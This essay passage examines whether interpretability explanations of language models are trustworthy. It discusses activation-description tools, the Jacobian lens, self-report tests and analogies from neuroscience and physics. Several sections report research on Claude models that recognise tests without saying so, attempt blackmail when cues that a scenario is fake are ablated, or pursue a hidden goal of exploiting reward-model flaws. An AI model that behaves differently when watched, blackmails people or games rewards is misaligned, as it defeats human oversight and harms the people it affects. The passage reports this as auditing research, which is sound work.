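Linear mappings can mislead too. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed that swapping activations along a direction can change the output as the explanation predicts, but by switching on a pathway that is normally dormant. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that such an explanation still lets people predict and manipulate the model. According to Méloux and colleagues, the dispute is about what the explanation is for. Wu's reply would satisfy an engineer who wants to change how a lending model behaves, but it should not satisfy an applicant who wants to know why the model rejected her, because a pathway that was dormant at the time played no part in the decision.

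### Limiting the mappings

The obvious answer to Sutter and colleagues is to forbid complicated mappings. On the task with the two names, the accuracy of linear mappings rose roughly in step with the model's own ability, as it should in a good test, and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

However, Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers have no independent proof that models store information linearly, and there is evidence that models store some concepts in other ways. Researchers will miss those concepts if they allow only linear mappings, but if they allow more complex ones they may find algorithms the model doesn't use. Even linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they can learn part of the task. Sutter and colleagues leave the choice of mapping to the researcher's judgement in each case.

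That may be too pessimistic, since there are other protections besides limiting the mapping. A researcher can train the mapping on some names and test it on others, then repeat the procedure on an untrained copy of the model. The 100% scores on random networks could not have passed either check. An explanation that passes both cannot be an artifact of the mapping, though other explanations may fit the results too.

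### Preferring the simpler explanation

When several theories fit the data, scientists often choose the simplest. Philosophers call simplicity an explanatory virtue, a quality other than fit that makes one explanation better than another. Explaining a wider range of things is also a virtue. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue for valuing simplicity in interpretability by connecting understanding with compression. Someone who understands a pendulum can replace a long list of its positions with an equation and a starting point. They admit that compression is not enough for understanding, since zipping a file doesn't help anyone understand it.

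*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which simplicity cannot determine which explanation is right. A network has one input, which is 0 or 1, and two neurons, A and B, that each copy it. The output is 1 if either neuron is on. If researchers ablate one neuron, the other still produces the correct output. The circuit with only A and the circuit with only B are mirror images, so they are equally simple by any measure.

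More interventions can distinguish these explanations. If the input is 0 and someone forces A on, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Forcing B on instead rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. The only explanation that gets every case right includes both neurons, either of which is enough to make the output 1. The two simplest explanations that passed the first test were both incomplete.

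Since large networks have a good deal of this redundancy, the example suggests that some apparent rivals are really parts of one fuller explanation. It also suggests what to do about rivals in general. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a simplified model that has to answer a chosen set of questions about the network, and defines its error as

error(e) = average, over the questions, of the difference between e's answer and the network's

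Here *e* is the explanation. If the questions are swaps and each answer is either right or wrong, the error is one minus the interchange intervention accuracy. Adding a question may rule out some explanations that had zero error, and it can never add new ones. Researchers can then use simplicity to help choose among those that remain, provided they present it as an assumption and not as a finding.

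How much an explanation accounts for may be a better guide to whether it is right than how simple it is. Nanda's account of the modular addition network also explained the late jump in accuracy during training, and a rival account would have to explain that jump too.

### Several true descriptions

A third answer is that there may be more than one right explanation. The modular addition network can be described as adding on a clock face, as combining waves, or as multiplying certain tables of numbers. These descriptions are compatible because they correspond to what the neuroscientist David Marr called the computational level (what a system does), the algorithmic level (how it does it) and the implementation level (what machinery it uses).

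This is right, but it does not cover the hardest cases. "A or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a" both describe a method, but they differ on which intermediate values the network computes. Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared only explanations with the same purpose and the same kind of simplification, so most of the competing explanations in their study cannot be reconciled by assigning them to different levels.

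The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms, but no experiment can distinguish between them. Similarly, if two explanations of a network made the same predictions for every possible input and intervention, believing one rather than the other would not change what anyone did with the network.

Researchers can't test everything on a large model, so they can't know that two explanations agree in every case. Suppose one explanation of a lending model is that it refuses people whose debts are more than half their income, and another is that it refuses people who owe more than £20,000. If everyone in the test earned about £40,000, both explanations would fit the results equally well. But only the second predicts that the model would refuse someone who earned £100,000 and owed £30,000.

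### What makes an explanation valid

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that researchers have something definite to find, because a network that can handle new inputs already contains an explanation of its behaviour in its internal steps, which researchers have to extract. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's, layer by layer. For the network with the OR and AND units, "a without b, or b without a" is behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful.

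They set four conditions for a valid mechanistic explanation:

- It concerns the model itself, without the software around it.
- It refers to things that really exist in the model, and not to convenient fictions.
- It gives a continuous chain of causes from input to output.
- It is falsifiable, so some possible result would show that it was wrong.

The best reply to Sutter and colleagues is that an explanation must be falsifiable. If an unrestricted mapping can fit any algorithm to any network, no result could count against an explanation that depends on such a mapping, so the explanation is invalid however well it scores. The theorem therefore shows that searching with unrestricted mappings cannot identify a network's algorithm, but it does not show that networks have no definite algorithms.

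These conditions are hard to meet. Anthropic's graph for "Austin" leaves out why the model attended to the word "Dallas", so the chain of causes has a gap. The graph is not yet a valid explanation by this standard, although replacing Texas with California gives good reason to believe the part it does contain.

Explanatory faithfulness again raises the question of which mappings to allow. To check whether an explanation's steps match the model's, a researcher needs a mapping that specifies which activations count as "OR is true". Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept something close to this when they say that every explanation depends on theory. For example, a researcher who uses a sparse autoencoder has already assumed that the model's features are linear and that only a few are active at once. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that a model's internal explanation of itself is unique. Even if they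 are right, the experiments by Méloux and colleagues suggest that the usual tests would often fail to identify it.

They also say that the best explanation depends on what people want it for. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can use a less precise explanation than someone who has to guarantee how it will behave. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* agrees that people are free to choose their questions, but argues that how well an explanation answers a chosen question is a matter of fact.

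This makes the sceptics' case weaker for some purposes than for others. An engineer who wants to stop a lending model using postcodes needs an explanation that correctly predicts what happens when she intervenes on them, and rival explanations that make the same predictions are not a problem for her. Someone who wants to be sure that a model contains no hidden plan to deceive people has to rule out every explanation that includes one. In a large model, nobody can list all those explanations, let alone test them.

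## Whether descriptions of internal activity in words can be trusted

An auditor looking for a hidden plan would save a lot of work with a tool that turned activations directly into English. Anthropic published two such tools in 2026. Researchers can also ask a model what is going on inside it.

Like reasoning traces, the descriptions from all three methods can be plausible without being faithful. Descriptions of activations need a check that doesn't depend on reading more words. Someone who doesn't know a language can check a translation from it in this way. If, according to the translation, a key is under the doormat, they can look there.

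### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

The natural language autoencoder that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026 has two parts, both built from copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives one activation vector in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and has to produce the original vector. If *h* is the original and *ĥ* the rebuilt version, the error is the squared distance between them:

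error = ‖h − ĥ‖²

Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to small errors. At the same time, it adjusts the reconstructor to rebuild vectors more accurately from those descriptions. The researchers report the result as a share of the variation between activations:

share explained = 1 − (average error ÷ average error from always guessing the mean vector)

A score of 0 is no better than guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. The autoencoders trained for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

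Fresh copies of a model write nonsense when they are first given an activation, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and write down what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained both parts on these summaries before the main training began. This is partly why the descriptions sound like reports of a model's thoughts. The researchers admit that this training steers the descriptions toward expected answers and introduces unknown biases.

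### Useful sentences that are false

The error formula does not measure whether a description is true or even readable. In some early runs without the summaries, the descriptions became garbled while the score rose. The two parts could in principle develop a private code, so the researchers paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly each time, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information.

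A false sentence can still be informative through its ordinary meaning. Suppose an activation comes from a passage about Korea's Joseon dynasty, and the description names a king whom the passage never mentions. The name still points the reconstructor towards Korean royal history, so it may receive more reward than a vague but true statement. Consistent with this, when researchers deleted single claims from descriptions, false claims related to the passage mattered more for reconstruction than unrelated ones. True claims mattered more than false ones, but only on average, so a claim's effect on reconstruction is a poor guide to whether that particular claim is true.

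Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had an AI judge compare the descriptions with the original text. Claims about the text's general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. A substantial share of the claims were false, and that share stayed roughly flat during training even as reconstruction improved. Claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, and the researchers now read descriptions for repeated themes.

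These results concern claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. There is no such direct check on a claim that a model "suspected" something, and a verbaliser that produces false quotations might also produce false claims of this kind.

### Acting on a description

One way to test a description without reading more of them is to edit it and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. If R is the reconstructor, the edit gives a steering direction:

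v = R(edited description) − R(original description)

Given a line about a man who saw a carrot "and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Descriptions of its activations at the end of the first line already mentioned rabbits. The researchers edited the descriptions, changing rabbits to mice and carrots to cheese, then added the resulting direction to the model's activations at that point. The steering worked about half the time, and some of the new endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The direction might also just have made the model more likely to output "mouse", because the edited description contained that word.

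A second experiment avoided this problem. The model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description, the model gave odd numbers more often than when they used a random direction. This is better evidence because the edit changed only the part of the description about the reward. But the behaviour was brittle, and the researchers could not reproduce it on the public version of the model.

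The most convincing check came from a fault in an early version of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case, references to Russian appeared in the descriptions well before the model switched to it, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the vodka to champagne. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. These examples are independent evidence, because they would have been in the data whether or not anyone had read a description.

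### Test recognition in Claude Opus 4.6

Before Anthropic released Opus 4.6, its researchers used the autoencoder to look for evaluation awareness that the model did not state. They later compared the autoencoder's descriptions with the model's own statements on 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of ability. They picked 50 random tokens from each response and generated a description for each token. They counted a response as aware if an AI grader found a reference to being tested in at least one of the 50 descriptions. A separate grader looked for places where the model itself said it was being tested.

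By this measure, more than 5% of the model's responses showed recognition of the test on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, no response stated that recognition. Stated recognition exceeded 5% on only one evaluation, a scenario that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the recognition rate measured from descriptions as 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, and below 1% on real conversations.

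Counting any one of 50 descriptions makes false alarms more likely. If one description in 1,000 wrongly mentioned a test, and the errors were independent, the share of responses flagged by mistake would be

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

For comparison, the researchers ran the same procedure on 50 real coding sessions. It flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations, and they treat this 4% as roughly the noise level. With only 50 sessions, though, the true level could be above 10%, so a score of 6% on an evaluation could be noise. Noise is a much less likely explanation for the 26%.

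It is harder to tell whether a description reflects what the model under study recognised or what the verbaliser inferred. The verbaliser started as a copy of Opus 4.6, so it can presumably recognise benchmark problems. In one case it described a response as "Consistent with swebench task format". It might have inferred this from an activation that represented only a certain kind of code, even if the model under study had not recognised the format. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this is possible in principle, but think it is less of a danger than it would be if the verbaliser could see the whole conversation.

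The researchers looked for independent support by making changes that should affect how likely the model was to think it was being tested. In one experiment, they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, for instance by turning an exam question about a compound into a message from a chemist who had just made it. Measured recognition of being tested fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were within the noise. But rewriting a prompt changes the text as well as the model's beliefs, so the descriptions would also change if the verbaliser were inferring them from traces of the text.

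Steering is a better test because it leaves the prompt unchanged. When the researchers added a direction associated with being tested, measured recognition rose on all six evaluations they tried, and when they subtracted it, recognition fell on all six. The fall is more informative because it suggests that the concept was already present in the unsteered model, whereas the rise shows only that the verbaliser can read a concept the researchers added.

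The measure can also miss cases where the model recognizes a test. On the blackmail scenario, it gave a lower rate than the model's own statements did. This was partly because it covers only 50 tokens from a response of several thousand, which will often miss the relevant sentence. But even descriptions of tokens right beside such a statement did not mention a test. The researchers use the measure only to compare evaluations, and a rate of 20% does not mean that the model believed it was being tested 20% of the time.

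### A lens that lists words

In July 2026, Anthropic released a second tool, the Jacobian lens, which uses a formula to turn an activation into a ranked list of words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start by calculating how a small change to an activation would change the model's final vectors, at the same position in the text and at every later one. A table of such effects is called a Jacobian. The effects vary with the context, so the researchers average them over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

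J = average of (change in final vector ÷ change in activation)

Multiplying an activation by J gives an estimate of the final vector it tends to lead to. The model's last step then converts this estimate into a score for every token in its vocabulary. A token scores high if the activation would generally make the model more likely to output it, now or later, even if the model is about to output something else.

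For example, the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" produced "spider" on the list at middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Swaps like this produced the expected answer in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer did. This suggests that the model was using the concept to work out the answer, and that the swap didn't work merely because the "ant" direction already contained a bit of "6".

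The swaps also show what the list leaves out. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 various tasks involving a Spanish passage, and replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model read the question.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
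| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Spot a French sentence inserted into it | Yes | Yes |

"Spanish" appeared on the list for every kind of task, but the swap had no effect on the last two kinds. A word can therefore be on the list without affecting what the model is doing, and the model can use information that the lens does not control.

Gurnee and colleagues compare this with the global workspace theory of consciousness, which holds that most of the brain's work is unconscious and that a small part becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. The directions that the lens reads account for at most a tenth of the variation in activations. When the researchers ablated the most active ones, the model's accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero in the strongest version of the test, but it still classified text about as well as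 before. The researchers take no position on whether models have experiences.

Outside opinion has been favourable but cautious. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* accepts that the lens finds something significant, but warns that it is easy to read too much into analysis done after the fact. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop global workspace theory, report in their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that Anthropic's paper was still changing while they wrote, partly in response to their questions.

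A more practical problem for an auditor is that a list of words doesn't show how the words relate to each other. As Sonnet 4.5 read the blackmail scenario, the lens listed "leverage", "threatening" and "murder" before the model had written anything. Those words would fit a model that was planning blackmail, had decided against it, or had recognised a test about blackmail. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 ordinary runs.

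### What the October revision corrected

Gurnee and colleagues warned that some lists made no sense to them. They did not know whether the cause was noise in the averaging, concepts with no single-token name, or real content they had failed to recognise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, have since found that noise was at least part of the cause. The first lens weighted every position equally, and some positions contributed very noisy effects that corrupted the average. Their new version, the J++ lens, sorts activations into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights that mostly discard the bad clusters.

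It also calculates the effects using a method from another variant, the R-lens. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* reports that the R-lens gives cleaner readings in early layers. The first lens had found almost nothing readable in roughly the first third of a model, and Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether those layers lacked such content or the lens was failing to detect it. The R-lens results suggest that the first lens was missing some content there.

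Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the J++ lens more reliably finds the intermediate concepts a model uses in its reasoning, so a word's absence from the original lists was weaker evidence than it seemed. They also filter out spurious words afterwards. Filtering would make the lists easier to read even if it didn't make them more accurate, so their tests on known intermediate concepts are better evidence of accuracy than how sensible the new lists look. They ask readers to treat the note as preliminary.

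*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the original lens did worse than the logit lens, an older method that applies the model's last step to an activation without correcting for the layers in between. The test used at most 150 text sequences instead of about 1,000, and GPT-2 is a small model from 2019. Gurnee and colleagues had studied large commercial models and said they did not know whether smaller ones have the same structure.

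### Asking the model

A model's report on itself is the easiest description to get, but Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 shows how wrong such a report can be. In 2025, Lindsey devised a test in which researchers know the right answer because they inserted it themselves. They add the direction for a concept to a model's activations, tell the model that someone may have implanted a thought, and ask whether it detects one. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Lindsey found that models can sometimes report what the researchers inserted.

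Researchers also need to run trials with no insertion to measure the false-alarm rate, in case the model always claims to detect a thought. Asking the model to name the concept is a harder test than asking whether it detects one, because a model guessing among 100 equally likely concepts would be right about once in 100 trials.

Gurnee and colleagues used a version of this test in 2026. When they inserted nothing but began the model's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought, its most likely answer was "elephant". The researchers had prompted this false report, but the answer was not random, because the lens had listed "elephant" while the model was reading the question. When they inserted other concepts during the question, the model named the right one in most trials. After they inserted "lightning", for instance, the model reported lightning when asked but did not mention it earlier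 in its reply.

They also traced these reports to a small set of attention components that pass the lens's concepts from one position in the text to another. Ablating those components reduced the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while ablating the same number of randomly chosen components did not reduce it. This is good evidence that the reports depend on an internal state and are not just guesses about what the researchers want to hear.

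But this is evidence about single concepts that someone inserted, and we can infer much less from it about a model's account of its own motives or feelings. When the researchers ablated the lens's directions, Claude models asked to narrate their stream of consciousness wrote in a flatter, more mechanical way. The same happened when the models described a person opening a letter from someone she had not heard from in years. The directions seem to supply language about experience in general, not just the model's own.

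### Checks that bypass the words

Inserting a concept gives the cleanest check of the three methods, because researchers know which concept they inserted before the model says anything. Outside the laboratory, there is usually no known answer to compare with the model's description. If someone asks a model whether it thought it was being tested, it may work out the answer only then, from the whole conversation, or it may lie. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore prefer their autoencoder, which reads a single activation from when the model was responding.

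The lens has better behavioural evidence on this question. In the blackmail scenario, the original lens had also listed words such as "fake" and "fictional". Gurnee and colleagues ablated the directions for these and related words in Sonnet 4.5. The model then said that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%), up from none. The listed words therefore corresponded to something that had been keeping the model from attempting blackmail in those runs. The 7% rate is open to the same doubts as the 8% that steering produced in the same model.

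Both tools were also tested on the model that Marks and colleagues trained to exploit flaws in reward models. At the start of the model's replies, the lens listed "reward" and "bias" even for questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", and it never did so for a version without the hidden goal. Anthropic reports that AI auditors with the autoencoder, but without the training data, discovered the goal in 12–15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. However, the verbaliser had an advantage because it began as a copy of the altered model and inherited its information about the made-up flaws. Its descriptions may have drawn on that information as well as on the activations. This doesn't matter to an auditor who only wants to find the goal, but it matters a good deal to anyone who quotes a description as evidence of the model's internal activity when it added chocolate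 to a recipe.

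## How it compares with scientific understanding of nature

People who complain that nobody understands language models may be asking for more than they ask of any scientist who studies nature. Biologists say they understand how a cell divides, although nobody can follow every molecule in the cell. Meteorologists understand thunderstorms but cannot predict which street the hail will hit.

AI researchers have much better access to the systems they study than neuroscientists do. Neuroscientists can record only a tiny fraction of the neurons in a human brain, and they cannot repeat a person's first viewing of a picture. Researchers who have a model's weights can record every activation, repeat a run exactly if they control the sources of randomness, and change any weight or activation to see what happens. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*,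 points out that this is far more than biologists can do with even the simplest animals, such as *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons.

This access also rules out some explanations for confusing results. A neuroscientist can suspect that the answer lies in a part of the brain she did not record, but someone who has recorded an entire network has to look for the fault in her methods or ideas. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) accordingly says that the main obstacle to a theory of neural networks is their complexity rather than their opacity.

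### Three video games on one chip

An experiment on a computer chip shows that complete access to a system does little on its own to explain how it works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. Engineers understand this chip at every level, so Jonas and Kording could check the methods' findings against how it actually works.

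Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected, accurately enough to simulate it. Jonas and Kording ran the opening seconds of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulation and treated the three games as if they were an animal's behaviours.

Neuroscientists often study what happens when part of a brain is damaged. To imitate this, Jonas and Kording fixed each transistor in the "on" position, one at a time, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

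| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(These published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

No transistor on the chip is specialised for a game, so none of the 186 in the second row is a "Donkey Kong transistor". Each helps with some simple job, such as adding two binary digits. If only one game needs that job done before it can draw its first picture, a fault there will stop only that game. It is correct that the fault stops only one game, but we learn very little from it about what the transistor does, and the result probably would not carry over to a fourth game.

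The recordings were misleading in other ways. Some transistors switched on more or less often depending on the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, much as some neurons respond to light. Jonas and Kording showed five of these transistors, which they knew had no direct role in setting the brightness. They also tested for influence between regions of the chip by checking whether past activity in one helped to predict activity in another. This method correctly found that the registers, which store numbers the chip is working on, affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

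When the activity of all the transistors was reduced to six underlying patterns, some of the patterns matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These signals are real and important, but finding them did not show how the chip carries out a program. None of the methods produced anything like the explanation an electrical engineering student could give, which is that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and sends numbers to a circuit that adds them.

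### What critics replied

Some neuroscientists thought they already knew that damaging part of a system does not necessarily reveal what that part does. NOI Group, which runs courses on pain, quotes the cognitive neuroscientist Steve Fleming, who learned as an undergraduate that if removing a part makes a radio whistle, that does not mean the part's function was to stop the whistling.

In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster objects that Jonas and Kording left out a more informative kind of experiment. Neuroscientists can stimulate small groups of neurons and watch how others respond. A researcher could do the same to the chip by setting the inputs of a few transistors and recording their output, and so discover that they form a logic gate. She could then work up to an adder and eventually, with the wiring diagram, to the whole processor. Benster admits that this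 might not work on a brain, because nobody knows whether a brain divides into modules as neatly as a chip does.

His objection matters for AI because interpretability researchers routinely do experiments of this kind. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that they are repeating the neuroscientists' mistake, and it counts both probes and activation patching among methods that merely map correlations. That description fits probes, but activation patching puts a particular value into a network to test whether a particular change follows. For example, when Anthropic replaced Texas with California inside a model, the model answered "Sacramento".

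Intervening on a system is not enough to understand it. Jonas and Kording's damage experiment intervened on a chip by jamming transistors, but it did not test a hypothesis about what any part computed. Someone who suspects that a group of transistors is an adder can set its inputs to 5 and 3 and check whether the output is 8. Jonas and Kording accept a similar point. They say that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them, and that the experiments would have meant more if they had isolated one computation at a time.

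Lindsay thinks artificial networks are better than a chip for testing neuroscientists' methods, because the networks share more basic features with brains. She also sees an advantage in not knowing how a trained network works. A researcher who knows that a chip contains an adder may think her method found it when her own knowledge led her to it. Lindsay would judge a method by whether it leads to hypotheses that hold up in new experiments.

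Some researchers have used artificial networks to test neuroscientists' long-held assumption that a neuron that responds strongly to one kind of thing must be important for dealing with it. Lindsay reports that such selectivity mattered far less to the networks' performance than the assumption would suggest, and that strong selectivity sometimes went with worse performance. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to explain a language model by listing what activates each neuron.

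### How a false theory explains a gas

Physicists do not track every molecule in a bottle to explain the pressure of a gas. They use the ideal gas law:

PV = nRT

In the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, P is the pressure, V is the volume, and n is the amount of gas in moles (a mole is about 6 × 10²³ molecules). T is the temperature measured from absolute zero, and R is a constant. Heating a sealed bottle of gas from 300 to 330 kelvin raises T by 10%, so the pressure rises by 10% too. We can predict this without knowing where any of the molecules are.

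The theory behind the law describes molecules that do not exist. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, cites the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who points out that it treats them as perfectly elastic spheres that take up almost no space and do not attract one another. Real molecules do take up space and do attract one another. The van der Waals equation allows for both:

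(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

The constant *a* corrects for attraction between the molecules and *b* for their size. For a mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre container, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 0.985 atmospheres and the van der Waals equation gives 0.981. If the same gas is compressed into a quarter of a litre, the ideal gas law gives 98 atmospheres and the van der Waals equation gives 61. Chemists know in advance that the simpler law works very well in the first case but is too inaccurate to use in the second.

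Other idealisations are much further from the truth. Vampire bats need to feed every night, and a bat that has found blood often shares it with one that has not. Biologists have explained this with a model in which pairs of bats repeatedly choose whether to help each other, and bats that return favours do better in the long run. The model assumes that the population is infinite and that bats reproduce asexually. The philosopher Angela Potochnik argues that these false assumptions are useful because they remove the effects of chance and of mixing genes, so biologists can see the effect of returning favours.

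This bears on whether an explanation must be true to give understanding. One defence of the view that it must is that idealisations communicate something true. A physicist who sets the attraction between molecules to zero is telling other physicists that it hardly affects the pressure, which is correct for a thin gas. The philosopher Michael Strevens gives an account of this kind. It is harder to apply to the bats, since chance and sex do affect how they evolve. Elgin and Potochnik hold that a model can give understanding partly because it departs from the truth.

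The two sides disagree less about actual cases than this suggests. Both can say that the man who blames vandals for an electrical fire doesn't understand it, because vandals didn't cause it. A good idealisation can be wrong about a great deal, but it has to be right about the causes it is used to explain. For example, moving molecules do produce gas pressure, and returning favours probably does help vampire bats.

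### When a simplified model of a network is good enough

Fleisher applies this to a popular tool called LIME, which explains one decision by building a small, readable model of how a network behaves on similar inputs. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs each through the network, and fits a simple equation to the results:

g(x) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each *x* is a detail of the input, such as an applicant's income, and each weight *w* represents how much that detail matters. LIME chooses the weights to make this total as small as possible:

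sum over the copies of closeness × (network's output − g's output)²

Copies that are closer to the original input count for more.

Critics have called what LIME provides "ersatz understanding" because its equation works nothing like the network and sometimes disagrees with it. Fleisher replies that the same objection would rule out the ideal gas law as a source of understanding.

Suppose that a bank's network actually divides an applicant's debts by her income and refuses her if the result is more than 0.5. An applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £18,000 scores 0.6, so the network refuses her. For small changes to her application, LIME would find something close to this equation, with both amounts in thousands of pounds:

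score ≈ 0.6 + (debts − 18)/30 − (income − 30)/50

If she earned £33,000 and owed £16,000, the equation would give 0.47 and the network 0.48, so both would approve the loan. The equation doesn't divide debts by income, so it is wrong about how the network works, but it correctly predicts what would happen if she paid off some debt and got a small raise.

Fleisher describes three signs that such a falsehood is an idealisation rather than a mistake. The falsehood makes the model simple enough to follow. It shows which details hardly matter, since LIME gives them a weight of zero or leaves them out. It also highlights the pattern people are interested in, which for the applicant is the effect of changes she could realistically make. He accepts that none of the signs is conclusive, because a completely wrong model can be simple too. The model also has to make successful predictions.

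By this standard, the equation would be a bad idealisation if it gave the postcode a weight of zero when the postcode had affected the refusal. An applicant who asks whether the bank treated her fairly wants to know whether her postcode had such an effect. Fleisher himself says that the bank fails to respect a person's right to an explanation if it gives her a reason that did not lead to the decision.

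### Knowing where the model stops working

The comparison with the ideal gas is weaker when it comes to knowing where the equation fails. For another applicant, who earns £90,000 and owes £48,000, the equation gives a score of 0.40 and predicts approval, but the network gives him 0.53 and refuses him. The error is easy to see here because the example includes the network's real rule. In practice, people use LIME because they do not know the rule, so they cannot calculate where LIME's equation will fail.

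Fleisher concedes that LIME and other tools often give conflicting answers about which details mattered most to the same decision, and that some of them can be deliberately manipulated. He concludes that successful uses may still be rare, not that the whole approach is misguided. This is a good answer to critics who say that such tools could never provide understanding, but it does not help someone who has to decide today whether to trust a particular tool's explanation.

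Scientists can sometimes find a model's limits without a deeper theory. Experimenters had measured how real gases depart from the simple law before van der Waals published his equation in 1873. Engineers could test LIME's equation on applicants who are less and less like the original one, and record where it begins to go wrong. But a gas departs from the law gradually as someone compresses it, whereas a network's output can change suddenly, as CLIP's did when someone stuck a label on an apple.

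Even an established science can fail to notice where an idealisation stops holding. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in 1940, four months after it opened, in a wind of about 40 miles an hour. Its designers had allowed for much stronger winds, but they treated wind as a steady sideways push, which was a good idealisation for heavier, stiffer bridges. They did not consider that wind could make a light, flexible deck twist further and further until it broke. After the collapse, engineers began testing models of long bridges in wind tunnels.

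Anthropic's graph for "Austin" handles this problem better than LIME in one respect, because its correction terms let a reader see how much of the computation the explanation leaves out. But the corrections are for a single prompt, and they do not show how well the explanation would work for other prompts.

### Which level to explain

The ideal gas law also works because it describes a gas at a suitable level. David Marr's three levels are easy to see in the chip. At the computational level, it adds two numbers; at the algorithmic level, it adds them digit by digit and carries; and at the implementation level, its transistors switch on and off. Jonas and Kording had complete data about the lowest level but could not work out the higher levels from it. Marr thought that trying to do so was a mistake in principle, and compared it to trying to understand how birds fly by studying only feathers,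 according to *how brain scientists forgot that brains have owners*.

A trained network may have no short description at a higher level. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. What the network learns is stored in millions of weights. People understand the code, but when asked how the network tells a cat from a dog, they can do little more than point to the weights.

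Lillicrap and Kording think that understanding requires a compact description. There are 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found such a short list of rules for Go. Knowledge of the world seems even harder to compress. A person may know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often carry them, but could not have worked this out from a general law.

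Lillicrap and Kording doubt that brains will turn out to be like gases. The molecules in a gas are interchangeable and soon lose all trace of their past, so a few averages describe the gas well. Each brain cell may be unique, and may retain effects of things that happened years ago. They conclude that scientists would do better to study how brains and neural networks learn than to describe everything these systems have learned.

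Researchers have found many circuits in networks since 2019, so they can now point to more than the weights. The argument about compression still seems right for a full account of a large model, which would have to include everything the model knows, even about balloons. But it matters less for a single behaviour. Anthropic needed only a few groups of features to give a useful explanation of why Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin".

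### A theory of how networks learn

Simon and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that a scientific theory of deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, is beginning to emerge. They call it learning mechanics because it would describe how a network's weights move during training, as physics describes how objects move under forces.

Part of their evidence is that simple laws describe some features of training surprisingly well. The best known are scaling laws, which relate a model's average prediction error to the resources used to train it. A typical one has this form:

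error = A × C^(−α)

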